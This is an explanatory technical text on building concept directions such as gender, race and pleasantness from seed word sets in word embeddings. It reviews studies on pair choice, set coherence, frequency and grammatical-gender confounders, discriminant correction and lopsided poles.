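Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own and trained new embeddings on the same corpora. They too found that the similarity to unpleasantness varied greatly between female lists. They could not match every detail of the original, and their New York Times corpus, for example, had 109,713 different words instead of 162,998. Their results make a programming error an unlikely explanation for the finding, but they used the same texts and lists, so the results do not extend it to other corpora.

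### How much one pair matters

Zhang and colleagues studied sets of one word each, using the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues one at a time. One of their measures is the projection score on the direction from one word to the other. The figures below are for this measure unless stated otherwise.

The ten pairs agreed on which side of zero a profession was on with a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Only about a quarter of the 320 professions were on the same side for every pair. "Surgeon", for example, was male with she–he but female with woman–man. On average, 66 per cent of the switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation, which was estimated from about 48,000 common words.

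Capitalisation and plurals also affected the results. Capitalising she–he changed few results (kappa 0.80), but gal–guy and Gal–Guy agreed hardly better than chance (kappa 0.04). On a closely related measure, "surgeon" was classified as male and "surgeons" as female, even though both were tested with she–he.

No single pair was reliable throughout. Zhang and colleagues also scored words for personality traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as desirable in men or in women. The scores from mother–father (kappa 0.45) and she–he (0.44) agreed moderately with the inventory. Those from woman–man (0.09) and girl–boy (−0.08) did not, although these pairs seem to define gender equally well.

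These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is for someone who wants to rank words. Zhang and colleagues measured scores from the origin, not from the midpoint of each pair, so changing the pair can change the sign of many professions' scores without changing their order.

But the directions differed. The average cosine similarity between the ten pair offsets was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. That is far above the average of 0.00 for random pairs, but it still allows large differences in individual scores. The more similar two offsets were, the more closely they agreed on which professions were female. The main argument for using sets instead of a single pair is that averaging several pairs reduces the influence of any one pair.

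### What shuffling the pairs can change

Antoniak and Mimno also tested the effect of pairing by applying paired PCA to the ten gender pairs, in embeddings trained on the New York Times. With the original pairs, one component dominated. "Herself", "her" and "she" were at one end, and "his" and "himself" were at the other, along with "baseball" and "pitching", since the articles came from the spring of 2016. When they shuffled the lists so that, for example, "herself" went with "man" and "woman" with "his", no component dominated, and "mother", "father", "son" and "aunt" were all at the same end.

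For social class, the first component instead explained more of the variance after shuffling than it did with deliberate pairs such as richest–poorest. Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced both patterns, though the first component usually explained more with the original pairs.

A difference of means cannot change in this way, because it depends only on the two averages. The invented two-dimensional embeddings from earlier show the contrast. "Man" is at (4, 2), "woman" at (2, 4), "king" at (7, 5) and "queen" at (5, 7).

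| | Matched pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First offset | woman − man = (−2, 2) | woman − king = (−5, −1) |
| Second offset | queen − king = (−2, 2) | queen − man = (1, 5) |
| Difference of means | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Top component of the offsets | (−0.71, 0.71), gender | (0.71, 0.71), royalty |

Both offsets in the swapped pairs combine gender with royalty. Averaging them cancels royalty, which is negative in one offset and positive in the other. PCA ignores the sign of an offset, so royalty adds up and becomes the largest component.

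Findings about shuffled pairs therefore don't count against the difference of means, but findings about different word lists do apply to it, because replacing a word changes the mean of its set.

### Set similarity and coherence

Set similarity is the cosine similarity between the two class means. If both means have length one and their cosine similarity is s, their difference has length √(2 − 2s), which is 1 when s is 0.5 but only 0.45 when s is 0.9. An error of a given size in either mean changes the direction of the difference more when the difference is short, so very similar sets tend to give unreliable directions.

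To test this idea, Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial sets, each with a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and compared pairs of these sets. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles, the first component explained less of the variance when the two sets were more similar (a correlation of −0.67). van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend in the Wikipedia and New York Times embeddings, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the two collections of Goodreads reviews.

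Good opposites can have high similarity because they share nearly everything except the property that distinguishes them. In the Google News embedding, for example, "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. High similarity is not a fault in itself, but it is a reason to check for words that are on both lists, or for two lists that represent the same thing.

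Coherence measures how far apart the two sets are along the direction. The whole vocabulary is sorted by cosine similarity with the direction, and coherence is the gap between the two sets' mean ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, sets with mean ranks of 500 and 9,400 are 8,900 places apart, which is 0.89 of the vocabulary.

Antoniak and Mimno used the Wikipedia embeddings to calculate the coherence of published word lists. They call the method WEAT, but the direction is a difference of means.

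| Two sets | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.933 |
| Female and male, the eight-word lists above | 0.909 |
| Female and male, long lists with words such as "sororal" and "manservant" | 0.375 |
| Asian and Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black and white surnames | 0.050 |

The last result arises because the two lists of 20 surnames have 19 in common. They overlap this much because the census data behind them cannot separate the two groups by surname. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the shared names and leaves (howard − nelson) / 20, so the supposed direction for race is just the difference between the surnames Howard and Nelson.

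Low coherence is thus a useful warning, but high coherence is weak evidence that two sets are opposites. Some of the artificial sets scored close to 1 in the New York Times embeddings, including a list of shops and restaurants paired with a list of sports. Those two lists are easy to tell apart, but they are not opposites.

Random words can score well on coherence because it is measured on the same words that define the direction. Suppose that each set has ten unrelated words with unit-length vectors, all at right angles to each other. Each word in the first set then has a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the difference of means, and each word in the second set has −0.22. In 300 dimensions, about 95 per cent of other random vectors would have cosines between −0.12 and 0.12. If the vocabulary were ranked by cosine, the two sets would therefore be near opposite ends. Testing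 the direction on words from outside the sets avoids this problem.

### PairDir and the soft–hard example

PairDir (Boutyline and Johnston, 2023) measures how consistently the offsets of the pairs in a set point the same way. The score for one pair is the average cosine similarity between its offset and those of the other pairs, and the score for the set is the average over all pairs. Unlike coherence, PairDir should be close to zero for random pairs. According to the documentation for text2map, a text analysis software package, Boutyline and Johnston found that PairDir consistently explained a direction's accuracy better than other reliability measures did.

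The package's worked example uses eight pairs chosen in an earlier study of culture for a scale from soft to hard. The scores come from the Google News embedding.

| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

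Delicate–dense has almost nothing in common with the other pairs. This fits the words' dictionary meanings, since the opposite of "delicate" is closer to "sturdy" and the opposite of "dense" is "sparse". The three highest scores also need some caution because they belong to three forms of the same two words. Near-duplicates raise each other's scores without adding information about softness.

The simplest remedy is to drop the weak pair, which raises the average from 0.169 to about 0.226. Boutyline and Johnston replaced one of its words instead:

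1. Keep "dense" and remove "delicate".
2. Try each of the roughly 100,000 other words in the embedding's vocabulary in its place, and recalculate PairDir every time.
3. Take the 100 words that give the highest scores.
4. Read through them and choose the one that, contrasted with "dense", best describes the intended concept.

The last step is essential because a word can score well by accident, especially among 100,000 candidates. For the same reason, the final set's improved PairDir is not independent evidence that the set is good.

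text2map shows a smaller version of the search, with 100 random words in place of the full vocabulary. The best candidates were "vomitous", "doosras" (a type of delivery in cricket) and "lopper", with scores of at most 0.057. Even these low scores may be too generous. The example adds each candidate pair to the original eight without removing delicate–dense, so two of the nine pairs contain "dense". Two offsets that share a word have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even when the other words are unrelated. Averaged over eight comparisons, that alone contributes about 0.06.

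PairDir depends on how the words are paired, although the difference of means does not. In the royal example, the matched pairs score 1 and the swapped pairs score −0.38, yet both give the same difference of means. A low score can therefore mean that the words are in the wrong pairs rather than in the wrong sets. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) describes a test that helps identify this problem. It calculates the similarities between the true offsets, shuffles the second words of the pairs 50 times, and checks how well the similarities distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. If the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, the pairing carries little information and PairDir is a poor measure of the quality of the two sets.

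### Names as a way of representing race

Race is harder to define with word sets than gender, because it has no equivalent of "he" and "she". Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared publicly available embeddings with surveys of what people believe about social groups. Across seventeen dimensions of meaning, the embeddings matched the surveys closely on average, but much better for gender than for race.

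*Anchoring race* (2026) tested which words give stable race directions in three embeddings, trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Directions that contrasted sub-Saharan African names with European names were more stable than the alternatives, transferred better between embeddings, and correlated most strongly with human ratings. American names transferred less well, which is a reason to be careful with the standard name lists, since most come from American sources. A contrast between African and European names is also not the same as a contrast between Black and white Americans, which limits how the better directions can be interpreted.

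Word sets can give a more stable direction and still define the concept unfairly. Antoniak and Mimno compared two published pairs of word lists for contrasting Black and white people, one made of first names and the other of social roles. The two role lists were less similar to each other than the two name lists, and the first principal component explained more of their variance. But the Black role list included "slave" and "criminal", while the white one included "manager" and "executive". These words build a stereotype into the direction, so using the direction to find that stereotype would be circular.

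### Set size, names and rare words

**Set size.** Ten good pairs are much better than one, but there is no ideal number for every concept. Suppose that all pair offsets have the same length and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of ρ. Two separate sets of n pairs would then give directions with a cosine similarity of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the gender pairs, where ρ is about 0.5, the angle between two such directions falls from 60 degrees with one pair to 34 with five, 25 with ten and 18 with twenty. For the soft–hard pairs, where ρ is 0.169, the angle is about 52 degrees with eight pairs, and reducing it to 25 degrees would take about 50 pairs. Because PairDir estimates ρ, it can also be used to estimate roughly how many pairs a concept needs.

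The formula assumes that new pairs are as good as the old ones, but in long lists they often aren't. Antoniak and Mimno report that Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) found only small improvements from adding pairs. The long gender lists in the coherence table also did far worse than the eight-word ones. It is better to stop adding pairs when the obvious words run out, and to repeat the analysis with a second list from a different source. If the two lists lead to different conclusions, the study should report both.

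**Names.** Names are useful when a concept has no better words, as with race, but they should come from the same country and period as the corpus. Many names do not occur in a small corpus. Others, such as Frank, Chip, Amber, Crystal and Ebony from published lists, become ordinary words if the text is converted to lower case, as Antoniak and Mimno did with theirs. Names can also change what a direction measures. Antoniak and Mimno cite Sedoc and Ungar (2019), who found that names and pronouns can produce different directions, some of which represent age instead of gender. Pronouns and family words are therefore a safer start for gender.

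**Rare words.** Training places a rare word on the basis of only a few sentences, so its vector is less certain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) makes this point and notes that, despite a vast amount of research with embeddings, there was no unified way to represent such uncertainty. Antoniak and Mimno also cite Brunet and colleagues (2019), who altered the training text and found that bias measurements changed more when the words were rare. (Frequency can distort a direction in other ways too, even when every word is common enough to have a reliable vector.)

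Antoniak and Mimno left out words that occurred fewer than ten times in their corpora. Ten is a low threshold for words that define a direction, since each word in a set of eight contributes an eighth of the set's mean. When removing a rare word, it is usually best to remove its partner too, so that "king", for example, is not in one set without "queen" in the other.

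## What the calculation assumes about where a concept lives

Subtracting one set's mean from the other's gives a direction for any two lists of words. That direction represents a concept well only if the two means differ, one straight line is enough to capture the concept, and the sets don't differ on average in anything else. It sorts words best when the words in each set scatter equally in all directions. Reading a score as a position between two poles also assumes that the poles are symmetrical. Real word sets rarely meet all five conditions exactly, so it helps to know how much error each failure causes and whether it can be corrected.

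### The class means must differ

An embedding could arrange numbers by their last digit, like a clock face with ten hours, so that 7, 17 and 127 share a position. A number's position would then show whether it is even. But the even digits form a regular pentagon, and the odd digits form another with the same centre. The even and odd numbers therefore have the same mean position, and subtracting one mean from the other gives the zero vector.

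*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports repeating patterns of this kind in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. Every system examined, from GloVe to large language models, had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The paper also proves that if the numbers are grouped by their remainder after division by T, the spread of the group means is proportional to the strength of the patterns that repeat every T numbers. Without any such pattern, the means coincide, and a linear classifier fitted to the vectors does no better than guessing the remainder. The clock has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers but none that repeats every two, so it has no direction for even and odd.

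Fu and colleagues also trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A linear classifier could separate the model's representations of even and odd numbers almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96, but it performed near chance when classifying numbers by their remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. Subtracting the mean of the other numbers from the mean of the multiples of three would still give a direction, but probably a useless one.

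Ordinary words can cause the same problem. Suppose that "boiling" and "freezing" lie at 4 and −4 on a temperature scale, and "warm" and "cool" at 1 and −1. The extreme words and the mild words both average zero, so the difference of their means is zero and doesn't capture how extreme a word is. Squaring the temperatures first gives averages of 16 and 1. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a general version of this fix, which passes every vector through a non-linear function before subtracting the means. But the new score is no longer a position along a line in the original space, and a flexible enough function will separate almost any two short lists.

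The failure is easy to miss because the means of two samples almost never coincide exactly. Dividing even a tiny difference by its length gives a vector of length one that looks like any other. Recording the length of the difference before scaling it, and comparing it with the lengths obtained by splitting the same words into two sets at random, can help reveal the failure.

### One straight line must be enough

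Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, describe what a text would have to look like for all gender offsets to be identical. They draw on an earlier proof about skip-gram and GloVe vectors that fit their text perfectly. In that case, he − she equals king − queen exactly when, for every word w,

P(w near he) / P(w near she) = P(w near king) / P(w near queen).

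For example, if "beard" is ten times as common near "he" as near "she", it must also be ten times as common near "king" as near "queen". Real text can meet this condition only roughly, so Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that policewoman − policeman may differ from woman − man, and that a few word pairs do not capture everything about gender in the embedding space.

Dev and Phillips found that their ten gendered pairs had one dominant direction, which random pairs lacked. They projected all 100,000 words of their vocabulary onto the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by the pairs' offsets, so the result reflects variation across the whole vocabulary, not just the seed words. This supports using one direction instead of several, but that direction may not be gender, since pairs such as chair–woman also had a dominant direction. The offsets of such pairs share whatever gendered words have in common,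 which may include being words for people.

Another experiment by Dev and Phillips suggests that the single direction combines several signs of gender. They swapped the words in each of 75 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", throughout Wikipedia. In the embedding trained on the altered text, two components stood out instead of one. The swap had reversed the explicit gender words but not the names and other signs of gender around them. These agree in normal text, so one direction can represent both, but they conflicted in the altered text, where one direction was no longer enough.

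A concept could also follow a curve. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell pointed out that Bolukbasi and colleagues had assumed, without testing it, that gender bias forms a linear subspace. To test this, they built a non-linear version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method using kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a kernel function implicitly maps the vectors into a space with more dimensions. A curve in the original space can become a straight line there. They then removed the gender component found by each version and measured the remaining bias.

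| Version used for removal | WEAT, word2vec | WEAT, GloVe | Accuracy, word2vec | Accuracy, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.622 | 1.749 | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| Linear | 1.327 | 1.160 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Radial basis function kernel | 1.321 | 1.166 | 0.716 | 0.754 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.319 | 1.165 | 0.715 | 0.753 |
| Laplace kernel | 1.311 | 1.443 | 0.720 | 0.914 |

The WEAT scores measure how strongly career and family words are associated with gender, with zero meaning no association. Accuracy is how often a new classifier could still tell stereotypically male and female words apart, where guessing would give 0.5. The non-linear versions did no better than the linear one, and the Laplace kernel did clearly worse in GloVe. Polynomial kernels up to the fourth degree did not improve the WEAT scores either.

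Vargas and Cotterell limit their conclusion to the kernels they tried. Their hypothesis is also weaker than the assumption behind a difference of means, since a linear subspace can have several dimensions. An accuracy of 0.70 after the linear removal shows that a lot of information about gender lay outside the subspace removed. These results are therefore evidence against some kinds of curvature, but they don't show that gender occupies a single line. The wide variation that Kresin and colleagues found among gender offsets also suggests that gender does not occupy a single line.

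Some concepts need more than one direction. Fu and colleagues cite Karkada and colleagues (2026), who found that the months form a loop in word2vec, as they do in large language models. Subtracting the mean of the winter months from the mean of the summer months gives a line across the loop, roughly from January to July. If the loop were a perfect circle, April and October would get the same score on this line. A second direction, from autumn to spring, would separate them.

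**A concept can have different directions in different domains.** In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether a concept has the same direction in unrelated kinds of image, using 46 networks that turn images into vectors. For the change from two to three, they used pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind, they matched similar images of two and three and averaged the offsets between their vectors, which amounts to a difference of means. They then measured how well this direction agreed with offsets from the same kind of image and from the other kinds.

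| Change | Above chance within one kind of image | Above chance between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |

Being above chance is also a low standard, because a direction that fits one domain well can fit another only weakly. In one network trained on images with captions, the offsets for spheres had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the direction computed from other spheres, but only 0.25 with the direction computed from fingers.

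This problem may be smaller for words because, as Sonthalia and colleagues point out, text about old coins and text about old buildings share the word "old". The images have no such obvious link. A user can still check by computing a direction from seed words in each of two domains and comparing the two directions.

### The sets must differ only in the concept

The worst errors usually come from other differences between the sets. To see how they enter, suppose that each word's vector is a sum of contributions from its properties:

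w = b + x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + … + r.

Here b is a part common to all words, c₁ is the vector for the first property, x₁ is how much of that property the word has, and r is whatever remains. Let the first property be the intended concept, with a value of 1 for every word in set A and 0 for every word in set B. Averaging each set and subtracting gives

m_A − m_B = c₁ + (average x₂ in A − average x₂ in B) c₂ + … + (average r in A − average r in B).

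Subtracting the means cancels the part common to all the words, along with any property that is equally frequent in both sets. Every other property remains in the result, scaled by the difference in its frequency between the sets. If 75 per cent of the pleasant words and 25 per cent of the unpleasant words are concrete, the result is the pleasantness vector plus half the concreteness vector.

If the vectors for pleasantness and concreteness have the same length and are at right angles, the direction is about 27 degrees away from pleasantness. Changing a word from abstract to concrete then raises its score half as much as changing it from unpleasant to pleasant. Five unrelated properties with the same imbalance would turn the direction 48 degrees away from pleasantness.

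Longer lists reduce the last term because random peculiarities average out. They do not reduce the difference in concreteness if the new words have the same imbalance. Such a systematic difference is a confounder. The simplest remedy is to balance the sets by replacing some concrete pleasant words with abstract ones, but this works only for properties the user has thought of and can vary.

### Word frequency

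Word frequency is a confounder that can't be spotted by reading the word lists. Ethayarajh and colleagues show how scaling the word vectors to length one can introduce it. Suppose a neutral word has a dot product of 6 with both "x" and "y", and so scores zero on x − y. If x has length 3 and y has length 2, scaling both to length one changes the dot products to 2 and 3, and the neutral word now scores −1, which puts it on the "y" side. The squared length of a word vector grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. In the case they analyse, with one word in each set and vectors that fit the text perfectly, a neutral word therefore scores zero after scaling only if the two words are equally frequent.

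They note that words for men and women usually have partners of similar frequency, but that pleasant and unpleasant words may not. This possible mismatch strengthens Dev and Phillips's advice against scaling the vectors. Even without scaling, if one set contains more frequent words, any part of the space that reflects frequency will affect the difference between the means.

Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, isolated the effect of word frequency by shuffling all the words in a corpus. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its associations with other words, so any pattern that remains in the gender scores cannot come from how the text described men and women. Frequent words still tended to get male scores in skip-gram and GloVe vectors trained on the shuffled text, and rare words still tended to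 get female scores in GloVe.

Word frequency can even change how words rank along a concept direction. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) compares corpora in which the frequency of "he" varies while that of "she" stays almost constant. In GloVe, as "he" became more common, the gender scores of frequent and rare words moved in opposite directions, regardless of whether people judged the words to be male, female or neutral. This reversed the ranking of some words, which moving the zero point cannot correct.

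van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, show how such an effect can produce a convincing but mistaken finding. From 1.12 billion tweets, they selected samples for 214 American metropolitan areas and used them to adapt a word2vec embedding to each area. They then measured how much more strongly pleasant words went with white names than with Black ones. The result correlated with five other measures, including tests of implicit bias (0.23) and residential segregation (−0.19). The correlations survived controls for poverty, education, population and region.

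However, none of the five remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones. The link with implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They attribute this to people using positive words more often than negative ones, and to embeddings tending to put frequent words near each other. The pleasant pole therefore partly reflects word frequency. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely mention Black names, and the names look unpleasant because they are rare.

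Their case is stronger for some measures than for others. The coefficient for segregation fell only to −0.12, as it did with the ordinary controls. Three of the five correlations were also in the wrong direction from the start. Areas with higher scores had less segregation, less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action, which alone was reason to doubt that the score measured prejudice. Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the frequency of the seed words or using embeddings that do not encode frequency.

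### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a grammatical gender, including words for objects. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that nouns for inanimate things have embeddings closer to those of nouns of the same gender than to those of nouns of a different gender. This happens because articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so a feminine noun appears with feminine articles and adjectives, just as a word for a woman does.

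Grammatical gender is a severe confounder in Spanish because nearly all the words in a female set are grammatically feminine and nearly all those in a male set are masculine. The difference between the means therefore includes almost the whole vector for grammatical gender, and there are too few exceptions to balance the sets. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that this effect is larger than the associations between gender and topics that researchers usually want to measure.

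Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, dealt with it by finding two directions. For grammatical gender, they trained a linear classifier on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. It predicted the gender of other nouns with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. For gender in meaning, they applied PCA to the offsets of pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. They then subtracted from the second direction its component along the first:

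corrected direction = d − (d · g) g,

where d is the original gender direction and g is the grammatical one. With a dot product of 0.389, this turns d by about 23 degrees. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most inanimate nouns then lay near zero, while words such as "enfermero" and "enfermera" (male and female nurse) lay on opposite sides.

The correction may remove too much, because the grammatical direction probably also contained some gender in meaning. The feminine nouns that defined it included words such as "woman". *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) likewise argues that a credible measurement needs a cleaner grammatical direction.

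A more thorough solution is to change the text before training. Gonen and colleagues neutralised the signs of grammatical gender in the words around each noun. This removed the effect and improved the embeddings, but it required careful use of a program that analyses the language's word forms. Subtracting a gender direction from the trained vectors did not remove the effect.

### Controlling for other concepts

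If the user knows which other properties each word has, regression can separate those properties. A regression that predicts the word vectors from a single yes-or-no label gives exactly the difference of means. Adding more labels gives one vector for each property, with the other properties held constant. In the example with concrete and pleasant words, this amounts to comparing pleasant words with unpleasant ones separately within the concrete words and within the abstract words. Both comparisons give the pleasantness vector without any concreteness.

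In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) applied this idea to photographs of objects and their captions. They labelled every image for 256 visual concepts and estimated all the directions together with ridge regression, which keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or closely related. They measured the overlap between directions as the root mean square of their dot products. Replacing differences of means with the regression, without changing the embeddings, reduced the overlap from 0.171 to 0.111. Retraining part of the network to push the directions apart reduced it to 0.057.

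Two concepts may have related directions, so less overlap is not necessarily more accurate. The differences of means were also better than the full method at detecting which concepts an image contained, scoring 0.907 against 0.868, where guessing scores 0.5. Correlated concepts help with detection, although including them in a direction is an error when the goal is to isolate one concept.

Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that their method controls only for concepts in its dictionary, and that the language model that produced their labels may make mistakes. For word vectors, the method needs many words labeled for every property of interest, and sixteen seed words are far too few to separate ten properties reliably.

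### Scatter and the best separating direction

The difference of means is the best direction for telling the two sets apart if the words of each set follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same scatter in all directions. If the scatter is uneven, another direction can separate the sets better, even when they differ only in the intended concept.

The scatter is described by a covariance matrix, Σ, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Suppose that both sets are Gaussian with the same Σ, and that a new word x is equally likely to come from either. The best guess depends on which set makes x more probable. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is

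−½ (x − m_A)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m_A) + ½ (x − m_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m_B).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. This leaves

(m_A − m_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + a constant.

The word x therefore matters only through its dot product with

w = Σ⁻¹ (m_A − m_B).

This is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher published in 1936. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it matches the difference of means when the scatter is equal in all directions. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), logistic regression, a common linear classifier, also finds the discriminant direction given enough Gaussian data with a shared covariance.

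Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, and the difference of means is (2, 1). Multiplying that difference by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.8, so they are about 37 degrees apart. The table compares them after scaling each to length one.

| | Difference of means | Corrected direction |
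|---|---|---|
| Gap between the class means | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| Standard deviation within each set | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Words on the wrong side of the midpoint | 27% | 24% |

The gap in the first coordinate is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, so both coordinates are equally informative. The difference of means gives the first coordinate too much weight. Correcting this turns the direction by 37 degrees but only reduces the error rate from 27 to 24 per cent.

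With these variances, 37 degrees is also the largest possible angle. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine between the two directions is at least 2√κ / (κ + 1). This lower bound is 0.8 when κ is 4, but about 0.2 when κ is 100, which allows angles of up to 79 degrees.

Very uneven scatter can hide a large difference between means. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as their Transformer. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger pattern that repeated every ten numbers than the Transformer's, so the class means for the ten last digits were further apart. Yet a linear classifier did no better than chance at predicting the last digit, because numbers with the same last digit scattered widely and unevenly around their mean. Even the best direction separated the classes only about a hundredth as well as in the Transformer,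 so correcting for the covariance could not have solved the problem.

### Estimating the correction from a short list

The corrected direction requires an estimate of Σ, which is hard to get from a few words. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) points out that the estimate becomes unreliable or impossible to invert when the number of dimensions is close to or exceeds the number of examples. Two sets of eight words vary around their means in at most 14 dimensions. In a 300-dimensional embedding, the estimated variance is therefore zero in the other 286, and the estimate of Σ has no inverse.

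The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction. In the two-dimensional example, adding 1 reduces the angle between the resulting direction and the difference of means from 37 to 25 degrees, and adding 10 reduces it to about 6. With a very large λ, the two directions are practically the same.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that, with short lists and a very small λ, the result approaches the part of the difference that lies outside all the directions in which words of the same set vary. In that limit, all the words in set A get one score and all the words in set B get another. Two lists of random words would separate just as perfectly. For a handful of seed words, the plain difference of means is usually safer. Someone who wants the correction should estimate Σ from many more words.

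### When to use which direction

The corrected direction, like other classifier normals, is suited to sorting new words if there are enough words to estimate it, while the difference of means is suited to describing the average change from one set to the other. Using the corrected direction as a description can be misleading. Suppose that the difference of means is (2, 0), that both coordinates have a variance of 1, and that their correlation within each set is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both sets, so on its own it contains no information about the concept. But the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), because the second coordinate is correlated with the noise in the first and the classifier can use it to subtract some of that noise. This increases the gap between the sets from 2 standard deviations to 3.3. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*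 (2026) analyses such a coordinate, called a suppressor, and notes that the best classifier gives it weight although it is unrelated to the classes. If the second coordinate were formality, a reader of this direction might wrongly conclude that the concept includes informality.

The correction can reduce the effect of some confounders. In the earlier example, concreteness varies within both sets, so dividing by the variance gives it less weight. If all other scatter has a variance of 0.1 in every direction, the angle from pleasantness falls from 27 to about 10 degrees. But the correction does little about grammatical gender, which hardly varies within a set of Spanish words for women, because the calculation can't distinguish a confounder shared by every word in a set from part of the concept.

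### The poles must be symmetrical

A score on a line between two poles suggests that both poles contribute equally to it. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study in *Social Science Computer Review*, tested this for race. The researchers contrasted African names with European ones in embeddings trained on Google News, South African news, and Wiki-News, a mixture of Wikipedia, web pages and news. They then scored 180 everyday words, such as words for tools and places, that a panel had rated as racially neutral on average.

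In Wiki-News, at least 99 per cent of the neutral words fell on the European side, with average scores between −0.24 and −0.31 depending on the names. In the other two embeddings, the averages were about −0.04 with all the names combined. The researchers conclude that whiteness is the unmarked default, meaning that ordinary vocabulary lies closer to it. They had expected Wiki-News, the general-purpose embedding, to show the weakest effect, but it showed the strongest.

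This conclusion depends partly on the zero point. The study treats zero as the midpoint between the poles, which is true only if the two class means have the same length. When nearly every word falls on one side, a shift that affects all words equally could plausibly explain part of the result. Word frequency also matters. With 189 rare neutral words instead of common ones, the average was close to zero in the South African embedding and moved slightly towards the African side in Google News for most sets of names, but the Wiki-News result still held. The five raters also disagreed a lot about which words were neutral, although the study kept only words with a low average rating for racial association.

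The study also found that one pole can dominate the scores. The researchers scored each word against the African mean alone and the European mean alone, then checked which of these scores better predicted the word's score on the combined direction. The African pole dominated in Google News and the European pole in the South African embedding. In Wiki-News, the result depended on which names they used. In 87 per cent of comparisons, the dominant pole was the one with more variation in the neutral words' separate scores.

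Because the method subtracts one pole's scores from the other's, the pole whose scores vary more has more influence on the difference. If scores for one pole have a standard deviation of 3, scores for the other have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the first pole accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the difference. The difference then mostly measures association with that pole, even if both word sets contain the same number of words. Reporting each word's similarity to both means, alongside the difference, lets readers see this imbalance.

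Gender directions can be lopsided too. Zhou and colleagues found that female occupation words in Spanish lay further towards the female side than the matching male words did towards the male side. When they aligned Spanish with English, "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" (male lawyer) than to "abogada" (female lawyer). Dev and Phillips point out that "man" can also mean humankind or any person, and occurs in exclamations such as "oh man". The male end of the direction therefore partly represents people in general, and a word can score as male just because it occurs in general statements about people.

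### What a male–female line leaves out

Zhou and colleagues say they follow earlier work in considering only binary gender. The effect is clearest near the middle of the scale. "Androgynous" might be fairly similar to both the male and the female mean, and "carburettor" to neither, but subtracting one similarity from the other gives about zero for both words. Keeping the two similarities separate would distinguish them.

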